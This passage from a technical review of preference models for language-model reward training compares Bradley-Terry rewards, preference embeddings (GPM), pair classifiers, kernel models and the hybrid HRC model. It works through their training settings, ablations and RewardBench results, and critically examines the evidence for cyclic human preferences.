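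The support for the method comes from its experiments, because the theoretical argument is weaker. Luo and colleagues derive an approximate link between Bradley-Terry training and principal components, but they assume that the differences average to zero and leave one constant unspecified. That constant is −1/4, and with this value the equation's only solution is a reward of zero for every response.

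### A more detailed representation does not rescue a scalar reward

A developer might hope to improve a scalar reward by giving it a more detailed description of each response. Dong and colleagues show why this can fail. They split a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible value, into the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that are not additive, and the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. (The representation here is the input to a scalar reward, not a preference embedding.)

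Their example uses a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next with a probability of 67%, like the votes of the three raters with rotated rankings. Response A has only the first of two features, B has only the second, and C has both. A representation that records only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so the 67% preference for A over B and the 33% preference for C over B average to 50%. With every preference now at 50%, equal rewards fit perfectly, and the excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is all embedding loss.

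With both features, the representation distinguishes all three responses and the embedding loss falls to zero. But the cycle is now visible, and a scalar reward still does best by treating the responses as equal. The agreement cost is therefore 0.057, and the total is unchanged. A preference embedding or a pair classifier using the same two features could reduce the total to zero.

Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation distinguishes more responses, a lower bound on the embedding loss can only fall and a lower bound on the frequency of cycles can only rise. They do not prove that the agreement loss always rises. A finer representation also cannot make the lowest achievable total loss worse, because the rewards assigned under the coarser representation are still available. They did measure a higher total loss at fine levels of detail, but this must have come from how they fitted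 or estimated the rewards, or from groups that did not subdivide the coarser ones.

They also consider training the representation and the reward together, in repeated rounds that make highly rewarded responses more common. This process is not guaranteed to reduce either part of the loss. It can settle only when all responses in the data have the same reward, at which point the reward model no longer ranks any of them above another.

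### Pair classifiers and their order effects

A pair classifier processes the prompt and both responses as one text. Zhang and colleagues describe two designs. In one, separators divide the three parts, and a small layer applied at the end of the text outputs the preference. In the other, developers instruct the language model to answer 1 or 2 and train its score for one chosen token to serve as the preference score.

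A pair classifier takes both responses as input, so it can compare their details and detect, for example, that two answers agree until the fourth step of a calculation and then diverge. An embedding model has to reduce each response to a few numbers without access to the other, and those numbers may omit the detail that decides the comparison. A pair classifier can also represent any table of scores, since nothing links its output for one pair to its output for another.

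The same freedom allows the classifier to give inconsistent preferences when the responses are swapped. These language models process text from left to right, so their representation of the second response depends on the first, but not the reverse. Developers usually shuffle the order in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. They give no figures for trained pair classifiers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias as a judge shows how large the effect can be in a general-purpose model.

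Running the classifier in both orders removes the asymmetry. Let g(i, j) be its log-odds for i when i comes first. The combined score is

s(i over j) = [g(i, j) − g(j, i)] / 2

Suppose the classifier gives A log-odds of 2.6, or a 93% chance of being preferred, when A comes first. When B comes first, it gives B log-odds of −1.4, so A's are 1.4, or 80%. The combined score is the average of A's log-odds in the two orders, (2.6 + 1.4)/2 = 2, or 88%. Half the difference, (2.6 − 1.4)/2 = 0.6, is the advantage of coming first. The combined score is skew-symmetric for any classifier, but it requires running the classifier twice per pair.

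### Kernel models of inconsistent preferences

Kernel models predict the preference between two new responses from their similarity to responses in the training data. They need a kernel, a function κ that measures how similar two responses are. For a new pair a and b, each training comparison in which people preferred c to d contributes

κ(a, c)·κ(b, d) − κ(a, d)·κ(b, c)

multiplied by a learned weight. The contribution is large if a resembles c and b resembles d. If those similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the crosswise similarities κ(a, d) and κ(b, c) are 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. Swapping a and b reverses the sign, so the score is skew-symmetric.

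The choice of formula determines whether the model can represent cycles. Replacing the products with κ(a, c) − κ(a, d) − κ(b, c) + κ(b, d) makes the score a number for a minus a number for b, which is a scalar reward model and cannot represent cycles. With the products, the model is closely related to an embedding. If κ is the dot product of two feature lists, each training comparison adds one block to the score, and the model learns only the blocks' weights. A preference embedding has few blocks and learns the vectors themselves.

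This makes kernel models attractive for small datasets when the developer already has a good measure of similarity. They are harder to use on large datasets because an exact fit typically requires the similarity between every two training comparisons, or ten billion values for 100,000 comparisons. Developers can avoid this by using an approximation.

### The hybrid model

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each response both a reward and a preference embedding, and adds the two scores:

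s(a over b) = r(a) − r(b) + sum over blocks of λ × (a1·b2 − a2·b1)

Huang and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Stratego, in which higher-ranked pieces usually capture lower-ranked ones. For example, a Marshal beats a Miner. But one special piece, the Mine, creates a cycle because it destroys a Marshal and a Miner can defuse it.

HRC runs one language model on the prompt and response. Two small layers turn the model's final internal state into the reward and the embedding, and a gate computes the block weights from the prompt alone, as in GPM. HRC clips the reward to a fixed range and rescales the embedding to length 1. In the training formula, the gate's output multiplies both embeddings, so each λ is the square of that output. The developer also sets two constants that weight the reward and cyclic terms. With k blocks, HRC represents each response with 2k + 1 numbers, and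 scoring K responses still takes K runs.

HRC can represent the running example exactly with one block, which GPM cannot do with one unit-length block. If the embeddings of A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° and the weight is 1.27, the cyclic term is 1.1 on every link. The differences between the HodgeRank rewards of 0.57, −0.33 and −0.23 make up the rest of each preference score.

This is not the only solution. The embeddings can also point at 0°, 90° and 225° with a weight of 1.37, if the rewards are 0.67, 0.03 and 0. The table lists the reward difference first and the cyclic term second:

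| Preference | Evenly spaced embeddings | Unevenly spaced embeddings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 + 1.10 | 0.63 + 1.37 | 2 |
| B over C | −0.10 + 1.10 | 0.03 + 0.97 | 1 |
| C over A | −0.80 + 1.10 | −0.67 + 0.97 | 0.3 |

Both solutions make the same predictions, so they have the same training loss. But C gets a higher reward than B in the evenly spaced solution and a lower reward than B in the unevenly spaced one.

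#### The condition that separates the two terms

Huang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requiring the embeddings to have a mean of zero. The cyclic score is linear in each embedding, so a response's average cyclic score against all responses equals its cyclic score against their mean embedding. If the mean is zero, every response has an average cyclic score of zero, so any difference in average score comes from the rewards. The evenly spaced embeddings meet this condition, while the unevenly spaced ones have a mean of (0.10, 0.10).

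The condition comes from a theorem that any skew-symmetric score function splits in exactly one way into a difference between rewards and a remainder that averages zero for every response. As in HodgeRank, the reward is the response's average score. It therefore depends on which responses the average includes and is not a fixed measure of the response's quality. In the running example, C has a higher average score than B, but adding a second copy of C to the set reverses their order, with averages of 0 for B and −0.18 for C.

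HRC does not enforce the condition during training. Unit-length embeddings have a mean of zero if they point evenly in all directions, but they can also cluster on one side. In a one-block HRC model that Huang and colleagues trained from Gemma-2B-it on Skywork-Reward, the mean was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore contain part of the ranking.

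That part is probably not small. The mean embedding has a length of 0.53, on a scale from 0 for evenly spread embeddings to 1 for identical ones. Embeddings spread evenly along an arc of about 210° would have a mean of this length. One response could then have an average cyclic score of 0.53λ, more than half the largest score the block can give any pair. If the responses to a prompt had a mean of this length, the ranking would account for more than a quarter of the average squared cyclic score under any distribution of embeddings, and about 64% for the 210° arc. But Huang and colleagues report only one overall mean, and the means for individual prompts may be larger or smaller.

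A developer can correct the split between reward and cyclic score after training without changing any prediction. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the mean embedding m from every response's embedding, and adds to each response's reward the weighted cyclic score of its original embedding against m. For the unevenly spaced solution, this changes the reward differences to 0.9, −0.1 and −0.8, which match those of the evenly spaced solution.

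The correction matters if the developer reads the rewards as a ranking, treats the cyclic term as a measure of inconsistency, or gives the two terms different weights when training a language model, as Huang and colleagues do. A developer who only uses the total score can skip it. Even after the correction, a large cyclic term does not prove that there are cycles, as responses D, E and F show.

HRC with k blocks is a special case of a GPM with k + 1 blocks, provided the GPM's embeddings are not restricted to unit length. The extra block holds the reward and a constant. HRC therefore can't represent more than a slightly larger embedding can, but it may learn a ranking more easily. Huang and colleagues found that HRC improved on the best alternative by about one percentage point on benchmarks.

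### What an embedding gives up

A developer can sort responses by their scalar rewards, and adding a new response never changes the order of the others. An embedding only scores pairs, so ranking responses requires another rule, and reasonable rules can give different rankings. In the running example, average scores and average win probabilities put B and C in different orders. The copy of C also shows that a ranking based on averages can change when the set of responses changes.

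Because an embedding doesn't assume that preferences are additive, it also estimates them less precisely than Bradley-Terry when they are. Suppose the preferences among 16 responses are additive, every pair has the same number of votes, and no pair is lopsided. Bradley-Terry estimates the score for A over B from the direct votes between them and from the votes comparing each with the other 14 responses. This estimate has an eighth of the variance of one based on the direct votes alone. For an embedding with one block, the variance is on average about a quarter of what the direct votes alone would give. A model that treats every pair separately uses only the direct votes.

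An embedding is worth its extra parameters if they add less loss than a scalar reward's poor fit does. By a standard approximation, each free parameter adds 1/(2N) to the expected loss on new votes, where N is the number of votes in the training data. For 16 responses, an embedding with one block has 14 more free parameters than Bradley-Terry. With ten votes per pair, or 1,200 in all, they add about 0.006 per comparison. In the running example, Bradley-Terry's poor fit adds 0.118 per comparison, so an embedding would be the better choice, but it would not be if the preferences were nearly additive. These figures assume that the developer fits separate vectors to one table of votes. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so for a trained model only a test on held-out comparisons can show whether an embedding is better.

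### What an embedding still cannot express

An embedding model outputs one probability per pair, and the probabilities for the two orders add up to 100%. This format leaves out some of what happens when people compare responses, however many blocks the model has.

People may compare A and B differently when they can also see C. In the decoy effect, which marketing researchers have studied since the 1980s, adding an option that resembles A but is clearly worse makes A more popular relative to B. An embedding model can't represent this effect because its score for A over B depends only on the prompt and those two responses. Scalar rewards and ordinary pair classifiers have the same limit, and only a model that processes all the displayed responses can avoid it. Embeddings also have no standard formula for how often people pick each of three responses, whereas with scalar rewards the probability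 of each choice is proportional to e raised to its reward.

**The order of presentation.** Skew-symmetry keeps the model's predictions consistent when two responses swap places, but it also prevents the model from representing raters' bias towards the response on the left. Suppose that being on the left adds 0.6 to a response's score, and the interface always shows A to the left of C. Without the bias, people would prefer C by 0.3, but the votes favour A by 0.3. An embedding model trained on these votes would wrongly predict that people prefer A to C, and the cycle would disappear. Randomising the sides largely solves the problem. If the dataset records which response was on the left, the developer can also add a learned constant to that response's score during training and drop it afterwards.

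**Separate groups of raters.** Pooled votes do not show whether raters fall into groups, so neither an embedding nor a pair classifier trained on them can represent the groups. If 60% of raters prefer the winner in every pair, for example, nobody can tell from the model whether the same 40% are outvoted each time. To represent the groups, the developer can add information about who cast each vote as an extra input, or fit a separate reward for each user, as Luo and colleagues do.

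**Ties and even splits.** A score of 0 can mean that everyone finds two responses equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. The first case is common for near-identical answers, and the second for divisive jokes or political questions. If raters can vote for a tie, the developer can add a threshold t, so that i wins with probability σ(s − t), j wins with probability σ(−s − t), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With s = 0 and t = 0.5, each response wins 38% of the time and 24% of votes are ties.

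A fixed threshold t predicts the same share of ties for every pair with a score of 0, whether the two answers are nearly identical or people disagree about which is better. To separate these cases, t has to vary from pair to pair but stay the same when the two responses swap places. The dot product of the two embeddings also stays the same after a swap, so t could depend on it, but the model would have to learn how from data that include ties.

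## Building and training the model

GPM adds a small embedding head and a small scale gate to an existing language model. The embedding head turns each response into a preference embedding. Training uses ordinary comparisons between responses, as it does for a scalar reward model.

### From text to a preference score

The language model reads the prompt followed by the response. Its final hidden state at the last token is a list of numbers that represents both. A scalar reward model turns this list into one number, while GPM's embedding head turns it into 2k numbers. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, a reward layer needs 2,048 weights and an embedding head with three blocks (k = 3) needs 12,288, which is negligible in a model with billions of parameters.

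GPM then divides the vector by its length, so every embedding has length 1. The scale gate computes one non-negative weight per block from the prompt. The language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on the response, and a single run can produce the inputs for both the gate and the embedding head.

Suppose a model with two blocks compares responses A and B from the running example. The head outputs (2, 2, 2, 2) for A, which has length 4, and (1, 5, 5, 7) for B, which has length 10. Dividing by the lengths gives

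A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), B = (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7)

first block: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

second block: 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

If the gate gives the blocks weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the raw score is the weighted sum 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.20. GPM divides the raw score by a constant called the temperature, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. This gives a preference score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

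### The loss and its temperature

Let q be the raw score for response i over response j, τ the temperature, and p the label, which is the probability that the data give for i. The loss for the comparison is the cross-entropy

loss = −p × log σ(q/τ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−q/τ)

For a single vote, p is 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss with q/τ in place of the reward difference. (Zhang and colleagues write the temperature as β, a letter they also use for the KL penalty.)

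If several people voted on the pair, the developer can use their vote share as a soft label. In the example, a label of 0.88 equals the predicted probability p, so the loss is 0.37, the lowest possible value for this label. The slope of the loss with respect to the preference score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is zero here. Treating 100 votes separately also gives a total slope of zero, because the 88 votes for A each contribute −0.12 and the 12 votes for B each contribute 0.88. Soft labels save computation and remove some randomness from training. If the data provide scores instead of votes, Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising the squared difference between q/τ and the given score.

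The temperature matters because unit-length vectors limit the raw score to the largest block weight. With weights of 1 and no temperature, preference scores lie between −1 and 1, so the model cannot predict a probability above 73% or below 27%. It could not match the 88% preference for A over B, and even a correct prediction would have a loss of at least 0.31. A temperature of 0.1 allows scores up to 10, which correspond to probabilities up to 99.995%.

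The gate could achieve the same range by learning weights of 10, since predictions depend only on the ratio of weight to temperature. But the temperature supplies this scale from the start, so the model doesn't have to learn it during training. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 by tuning on a validation set. The model can also learn the temperature. OpenDILab's *Reward Model*, a toolkit for training scalar reward models, offers a loss that does this, and its documentation reports that the loss did better in the developers' own experiments.

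Anyone who uses the trained model needs to divide its raw score by the same temperature used in training. Treating the raw score of 0.20 as the log-odds would give a preference probability of 55% instead of 88%.

A low temperature also makes mild cycles harder to represent in one block. A cycle of three equal preferences needs vectors 120° apart. With a weight of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, each link has a score of 8.7, which is a preference probability of 99.98%. To represent links of 67%, like those of the three raters with rotated rankings, the gate would have to lower the weight to 0.08, and no pair of responses to that prompt could then score above 0.8. A second block removes this limit, because the vectors can have a length of only 0.28 in the block with the cycle and the rest of their length in the other.

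### The published recipe

Zhang and colleagues used one set of training settings for general preference data and another for their artificial cycles:

| Setting | General preferences | Artificial cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Skywork-Reward, about 80,000 comparisons | Four sets of 216 to 363 instances |
| Language model | Gemma-2B-it or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-it |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 2 | 50 |
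| Comparisons per update (batch size) | 32 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPUs (NVIDIA A800, 80 GB) | 8 | 1 |

With a batch size of 32, training on the general data takes about 2,500 updates per epoch and 5,000 in all. The learning rate rises during the first 3% of updates, about 150, and then falls along a cosine curve. The code truncates inputs longer than 2,048 tokens, so the embedding of a very long response doesn't reflect its ending. A developer with long responses should count how many exceed the limit before copying this setting.

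Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and temperature for HRC, and retrained GPM and Bradley-Terry for comparison. They trained with the AdamW optimiser on four GPUs.

The two papers may have used different versions of the Skywork data and of Gemma. Huang and colleagues trained on version 0.2 of the data, while the model card for a released GPM on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lists a cleaned copy of version 0.1. The card also lists the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the base model. Both papers use the name Gemma-2B-it, but Zhang and colleagues cite the Gemma 2 report for their model, while Huang and colleagues cite the report on the first generation of Gemma.

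### Do the gate and the unit length help?

Both papers include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a model and measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model prefers the better response in each pair. Its four sections are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy over the sections, in percent:

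| Language model | Numbers per response | Gate and unit length | Unit length only | Gate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemma | 4 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Gemma | 6 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemma | 8 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Llama | 2 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama | 4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| Llama | 6 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
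| Llama | 8 | 91.9 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

In models with a gate, scaling vectors to unit length improved Llama's results at every embedding size. It improved Gemma's only with six numbers per response and worsened them at the other three sizes. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless write that unit length consistently improves models with a gate. Averaged over the four sizes, Gemma scored 81.0% with both the gate and unit length, and 81.0% with neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest that letting vector lengths vary gives a small model useful extra flexibility.

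Huang and colleagues removed parts of HRC and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table shows how many percentage points each removal added to or took from the average:

| Part removed | Gemma, one block | Gemma, two blocks | Llama, one block | Llama, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | −1.14 | −0.36 | −0.40 | +0.37 |
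| Limit on the reward | −0.52 | +0.12 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Unit length | −0.79 | −0.34 | −0.97 | +0.58 |

Nine of the twelve removals lowered the score. But the twelve tests are not independent, because the three removals in each column are compared with the same full model. If that model had a lucky training run, all three removals would look harmful. The best Llama result in the paper, 71.25%, comes from a two-block model without unit length, not from a full HRC model.

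#### How large is the variation between runs?

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different results, and neither paper reports repeated runs. We can estimate this variation roughly by comparing the two papers, because Huang and colleagues also tested their retrained GPMs on RewardBench. For Gemma, their average scores were higher than the original paper's, by 0.7 points with two numbers per response and 0.4 points with four. For Llama, they were lower by 0.2 and 0.5 points. The typical gap is about half a point, though differences in the data or the base model may explain part of it. By this rough measure, a difference between two single runs should reach about one point before a developer takes it seriously.

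Scores on individual sections differ more between the two papers than the average does. For Gemma with two numbers per response, the Chat score rose from 77.4% in the first paper to 83.2% in the second, while Chat-Hard fell from 73.5% to 70.4%.

Bradley-Terry with Gemma changed far more, from 74.9% to 79.8%. Since GPM's results barely changed, the data and the base model probably don't fully explain the difference. Huang and colleagues divided the Bradley-Terry reward difference by a temperature of 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues give a Bradley-Terry loss without a temperature. This doesn't change which preferences a scalar reward can represent, but it changes how quickly the rewards spread apart during training. The first paper may also have had an unlucky training run.

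GPM with a single block offers a second check. There the gate only multiplies the score by a non-negative number, so it cannot reverse a verdict. It can affect accuracy only indirectly, by changing how the vectors train. Yet adding a gate at this size changed the average by anything from −0.8 to +0.8 points, which suggests that differences of this size are often noise. (The argument doesn't apply to HRC, where the gate sets the balance between the cyclic term and the reward even with one block.)

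Most of the ablation differences are therefore too small to interpret individually, but two patterns repeat across separately trained models. For Llama with a gate, removing the unit-length constraint on the vectors lowered the average at all four sizes, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Most of the loss came from Reasoning, which fell by 3 to 5 points at each size. One possible reason is that, without the constraint, the gate and the vector lengths both control the size of the scores, so training has two ways to make the same change.

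The other pattern is that, in models with unit length, removing the gate made little difference with one or two blocks but lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.3 points with three or four, for both Gemma and Llama. This fits the idea that the gate helps by reweighting blocks for each prompt, since more blocks give it more to reweight.

Keeping both parts is a sensible default, because they add almost no computation and unit length guarantees bounded scores. To find out whether either part helps on other data, a developer should train each version several times. If single runs typically differ by half a point, averaging four runs of each version halves that gap, and a true difference of half a point becomes detectable.

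### Training data with one pair per prompt

Data with one pair of responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle, so fitting it never requires the model to predict one. Each comparison only requires one response's vector to lie anticlockwise of the other's, and vectors on a short arc can satisfy every comparison. A scalar reward that memorised the data could fit it equally well.

A model trained on such data may still predict cycles, but only by generalising across prompts. Suppose people asking about a tax rule prefer an accurate answer to a friendly one, people asking for comfort prefer a friendly answer to a brief one, and people asking for a dialling code prefer a brief answer to an accurate but long one. A model that gives each type of answer the same direction under every prompt will then predict a cycle for a new prompt that has one answer of each type.

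That prediction may be wrong. The three preferences could also come from people who have a consistent ranking for each kind of question, putting accuracy first for tax, friendliness first for comfort and brevity first for dialling codes. GPM can represent this too, because its embeddings depend on the prompt. Both explanations fit the three comparisons exactly, so the loss is the same for both, and which one GPM learns depends on how the language model generalises.

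Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report how many Skywork prompts have three or more compared responses, so it is unknown whether their models were trained on any complete triples from this dataset. Their artificial datasets, though, include every link of each cycle.

A developer can count the triples in any dataset before training:

1. Group the comparisons by prompt, treating the whole earlier conversation as part of the prompt.
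2. Within each group, merge identical responses and list which pairs have a comparison.
3. Count the sets of three responses in which all three pairs appear in the list.

A prompt can have three or more responses and still lack a complete triple, meaning three responses that have all been compared with each other. Some datasets compare one chosen response with several rejected ones but never compare the rejected ones with each other. In such a dataset, a prompt with one chosen and three rejected responses has three comparisons but no complete triple.

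If the data contains few triples, the developer can collect comparisons of more pairs per prompt. A budget of 30,000 comparisons can cover 30,000 prompts with one pair each, or 10,000 prompts with all three pairs among three responses. The second plan covers fewer topics, but its data can contain cycles. It also halves the compute for each pass over the data, because an embedding model runs once per response and there are 30,000 responses instead of 60,000. This saving requires the training code to put each prompt's three comparisons in the same batch. Labels from a scalar reward model would not help the model learn cycles, because they never contain any.

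### How training can fail

Three failures are specific to embedding models, and accuracy on ordinary benchmark pairs may not reveal any of them.

#### Vectors on one side of the plane

If all the vectors for a prompt lie within a half-turn, a one-block model produces a ranking, despite using embeddings. A new model probably starts close to this state, because a language model's hidden states for different texts tend to be similar, and the head maps them to similar directions. Training data with one pair per prompt do little to move it out of this state. The off-centre embeddings that Huang and colleagues found in HRC suggest that trained vectors can also lie mostly on one side.

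To check for this, the developer samples several responses to each of many prompts and measures how often their vectors fit within a half-turn. Some will do so by chance. If n vectors point in random directions, the probability is n/2^(n−1):

| Responses per prompt | Vectors within a half-turn by chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 16 | 0.05% |

Comparing eight or more responses per prompt makes a useful test for cycles, while comparing three shows very little. If the embedding has several blocks, the developer should count cycles in the total scores, because blocks that each rank the responses without a cycle can still produce one when their scores are added. Finding no cycles is a failure only if the data contain some. If people's preferences are transitive, the model is correct to have no cycles, and a scalar reward might work as well.

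#### A block that contributes nothing

If the gate gives one of three blocks a weight near zero for every prompt, the model behaves much like one with two blocks. This can become permanent because the training signal that reaches a block's coordinates is proportional to the block's weight, so a block with zero weight stops learning. If the gate keeps its outputs non-negative by replacing negative values with zero, the gate's own training signal for that block disappears too.

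A block with a large weight contributes little or nothing if all the vectors are short or parallel in it, so a better measure than the weight is the average size of the block's weighted contribution over many pairs. A block with a low average may still be worth keeping, because it can help by taking up part of the unit length. The developer can test this by retraining with one fewer block and comparing the two models' loss on held-out pairs.

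#### Scores at their limit

A temperature of 0.1 allows near-certain predictions, which produce a large loss when they are wrong. With a preference score of 10, a vote that matches the prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, but a vote against it adds 10, as much as 14 comparisons predicted at 50%. Training on single votes tends to produce such scores because the loss on one vote keeps falling as the score grows. Training for many epochs makes the problem worse, and the usual sign is that held-out loss rises while accuracy stays the same. Soft labels and fewer epochs help. Raising the temperature after training also shrinks all the scores without changing any predicted winner.

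Unit-length vectors can also get stuck 90° apart. In one block, the score is proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors, and the sine is flat at 90°. If the model places B 90° clockwise from A when people prefer A, its prediction is as wrong as it can be, but a small rotation of either vector hardly changes the score. Training on that comparison then mostly lowers the block's weight, so correcting the vectors' directions depends on other comparisons. A high share of pairs close to 90° apart early in training is a warning sign, and a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up may prevent the problem.

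HRC's reward has a similar problem. A reward beyond the clipping range receives no training signal, and two responses that both exceed the upper limit get the same reward, however different they are. If many rewards are exactly at the limit, the range is too narrow.

If the model never predicts more than 73% and its training loss stays above 0.31, the temperature is usually missing from the code. A loss that stays near 0.69 means the model predicts about 50% for every pair, which happens when all the vectors point in nearly the same direction or all the weights are close to zero.

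## Testing what the model has learned

Researchers have tested GPM and HRC on artificial cycles, which no scalar reward can reproduce, and on standard benchmarks, which measure how often a model prefers the better answer. Both models do well. But the cycles did not come from human votes, and a scalar reward could in principle get every benchmark question right, so neither kind of test shows that the models have learned cyclic human preferences.

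### Artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues built their cycles from UltraFeedback's AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle if the criterion changes from one pair to the next. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Each of the four datasets leaves out one of the four criteria:

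| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The result confirms that a trained GPM can represent cycles, and that Bradley-Terry stays below its 67% ceiling. It provides little evidence about whether people's preferences are cyclic, because cycles are easy to produce by changing the criterion between comparisons. In the example, judging every pair on honesty gives the consistent order C, A, B, and comparing B and C on helpfulness instead creates a cycle.

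The same ratings can support two opposite cycles. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, rank from best to worst as A, B, C on honesty, B, C, A on truthfulness and C, A, B on helpfulness. Comparing A with B on honesty, B with C on truthfulness and C with A on helpfulness gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Comparing A with B on truthfulness, B with C on helpfulness and C with A on honesty reverses all three preferences. The direction of the cycle depends on which criterion the researchers assign to each pair, not on anyone's overall preference.

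The models receive the prompt and the responses but not the criterion. They can succeed by recognising the strengths of each response or by memorising its place in the cycle. A two-billion-parameter model trained for 50 passes over a few hundred instances has ample opportunity to memorise.

We can't tell from the test pairs which of these happened. Zhang and colleagues say they tested on the training dataset, but with different comparison pairs from those used in training. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the model predicts cycles for new prompts. It is also unclear how the pairs differed. If the test had consisted of the missing third links of cycles, a Bradley-Terry model that had learned the other two links would have got nearly every answer wrong, because after learning A over B and B over C, it would predict A over C. The actual accuracy of 50% to 63% suggests that the test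 also included other kinds of pairs.

Predicting a comparison left out of training would be hard for GPM too. With one block, the strongest possible preferences for A over B and for B over C put the three vectors at 0°, 90° and 180°, where C and A tie. The two training pairs therefore don't push the model towards predicting C over A. It could still learn to complete every cycle, and this rule would never fail on these datasets because every triple in them is a cycle.

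### Two examples without a change of criterion

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues present two prompts to show that cycles can occur even if the criterion stays the same. One asks for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center, and the other for details of a school cooking competition. For both, they claim the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and print these ratings:

| Prompt and response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
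|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts centre, A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Arts centre, B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Arts centre, C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Cooking, A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Cooking, B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Cooking, C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 18 |

The appendix contains no votes for any of the six preferences. It gives reasons why "some evaluators" might hold one preference and others another, so at most it describes a cycle in preferences pooled across evaluators. The reasons also change from pair to pair. For the arts centre, it suggests that evaluators might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for discussing the right institution, and C to A for thoroughness. The ratings contradict the first reason, because B scores 5 for truthfulness and A only 3.

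We can check whether a consistent rule could turn the ratings into the claimed cycles. Suppose a rater gives each criterion a fixed weight and prefers the response that wins on the criteria with more total weight. Such a rule can produce cycles, as it did for the rater who wanted two out of three criteria. For the arts centre, B beats C only on truthfulness, so a rater who prefers B to C must give truthfulness more weight than the other three criteria together. That rater can't also prefer A to B, because A beats B only on honesty and helpfulness, and these can't outweigh truthfulness and instruction following.

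The cooking example fails in a similar way. A is better than B only on instruction following, so for A to beat B, that criterion would have to outweigh the other three together. C could then never beat A, because C is worse on instruction following and better only on truthfulness and helpfulness. A rule that gives extra weight to large gaps in the ratings could produce both cycles, but the appendix doesn't propose one.

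As printed, response A in the cooking example also opens with a paragraph about the Mississippi Arts Center, apparently copied from the other example by mistake. Neither example is good evidence that people have cyclic preferences when they apply the same criterion to every comparison.

### A cycle with a dominant response

HRC was more accurate than GPM in the synthetic test by Huang and colleagues, in which a fourth response beats every member of a three-way cycle.

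A scalar reward can get at most five of the six pairs right, so only accuracy above 83% shows that a model has learned cycles. Huang and colleagues compare only HRC and GPM in this test, so their results don't show how close a trained scalar reward comes to 83%.

The test favours HRC by design, because the test preferences consist of exactly the two parts that HRC represents separately. It is useful for checking whether the architecture works as intended. But its cycles, like those in the GPM test, come from switching criteria in UltraFeedback ratings, so it provides no evidence that real preferences have this structure.

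### Results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The table compares the original RewardBench results for GPM with the rerun by Huang and colleagues, and adds their results on RewardBench 2, where random guessing would usually succeed 25% of the time. All results are average accuracies in percent:

| Language model | Preference model | Numbers per response | RewardBench, original test | RewardBench, rerun | RewardBench 2 |
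|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Bradley-Terry | 1 | 74.85 | 79.76 | 55.93 |
| Gemma | GPM | 2 | 80.33 | 80.99 | 55.32 |
| Gemma | GPM | 4 | 80.43 | 80.79 | 56.40 |
| Gemma | GPM | 6 | 82.29 | – | – |
| Gemma | GPM | 8 | 81.00 | – | – |
| Gemma | HRC | 3 | – | 82.20 | 57.63 |
| Gemma | HRC | 5 | – | 81.78 | 57.12 |
| Llama | Bradley-Terry | 1 | 90.56 | 90.46 | 70.10 |
| Llama | GPM | 2 | 91.37 | 91.14 | 70.08 |
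| Llama | GPM | 4 | 91.60 | 91.08 | 69.69 |
| Llama | GPM | 6 | 91.86 | – | – |
| Llama | GPM | 8 | 91.90 | – | – |
| Llama | HRC | 3 | – | 91.84 | 70.95 |
| Llama | HRC | 5 | – | 91.99 | 70.67 |

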